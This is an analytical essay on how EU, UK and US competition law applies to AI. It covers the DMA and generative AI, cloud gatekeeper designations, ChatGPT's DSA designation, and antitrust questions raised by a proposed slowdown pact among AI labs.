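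The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel thinks that extending the DMA to generative AI would be a mistake. CCIA's *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’* (2026) summarises the study, which the trade body commissioned. Schrepel finds three mismatches between the law and the technology:

- The DMA assumes that data stays within a particular service, but an AI company may use the same data in pre-training, fine-tuning and a chatbot's memory.
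- It assumes fixed points of access, such as an app store, while an AI agent chooses its connections as it works.
- Its rules against favouring one's own products concern the ranking of existing items, while a generative system writes something new.

The first two are real problems for anyone drafting rules. The third is less convincing, because an assistant that recommends a restaurant or a pair of shoes is still choosing between existing products, and its owner could favour some of them.

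Schrepel also objects that direct competitors would face different duties. Google has obligations under the DMA, for example, while Anthropic has none despite its large revenue. But the law is about the power to favour one's own products through a platform, and Anthropic has no phone operating system or search engine through which to favour its assistant.

Schrepel concludes that case-by-case competition law is the only workable approach. That goes too far, given how long such cases take. The Commission says that achieving the DMA's results through individual cases would have cost more and taken much longer. However, it is judging its own law, and DMA cases can also be slow. The Commission fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, 13 months after opening the first investigations. A year later, four of its seven non-compliance investigations were still open, including those into Google from March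 2024.

The EU has stretched an old category under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with risks such as illegal content. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see this as proof that the law can cover services that did not exist when legislators wrote it. But the designation came three years after they proposed it, and the new duties apply only to ChatGPT's search function.

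Britain's digital markets law has no fixed list of services, so the CMA can define an activity and write rules for one company. In October 2025 the agency designated Google for general search. The designation covers the AI summaries in search results but not the separate Gemini assistant, a choice the agency promised to keep under review. This flexibility avoids much of Schrepel's trap, but it creates more work for the agency and gives companies less certainty.

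The boldest step under the DMA so far was in cloud services, the part of the market where the 2023 predictions did best. On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as the first gatekeepers for cloud services (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). It had opened the investigations in November 2025 and reached a preliminary view by June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*.

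The two companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that they must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services offered on their clouds, and that they could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has chosen the right part of the market to regulate, but it is still investigating whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing. Easier switching should help a small developer that has built everything on one cloud, but it won't help much in a shortage, when no other provider has chips to rent.

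### Safety agreements between rivals

In 2026 some AI companies asked for relief from competition law so they could discuss slowing the development of the most powerful models. An agreement between competitors to hold back a product is normally a serious antitrust risk.

Four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow down, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm to people who pay for the companies' services. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evidence includes statements by two executives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs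 built the complaint on public statements, but they will need to show an actual agreement, because executives can call for the same thing without having made a deal.

US officials were suspicious of the request. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A later Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but accept that safety talks could take place under a different structure.

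Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on who has to follow it. If only the leading American companies paused for six months, rivals three months behind would have time to catch up, which would weaken any lasting advantage the leaders had. If the companies also persuaded governments to impose the limit on everyone, it could preserve the existing order. Regulators should therefore consider who is covered, how long the limit lasts and who can end it, as well as the companies' motives.

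In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. The Chamber represents businesses and did not name the contributors beside their answers, so their reasons matter more than how many of them took each position.

One contributor pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Under that precedent, companies may struggle to defend a slowdown by arguing that less competition is safer.

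That leaves room for narrower cooperation, such as sharing information about dangerous model behaviour or agreeing on how to test for it. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal routes for such work. For instance, they can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan.

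A letter of this kind suits an uncertain market better than an exemption from Congress, because officials can withdraw it if the cooperation turns into a cartel or the danger passes. But the letter is useful only if it arrives in time. One of the Chamber's contributors asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another wished for more confidence in the agencies that would write them.
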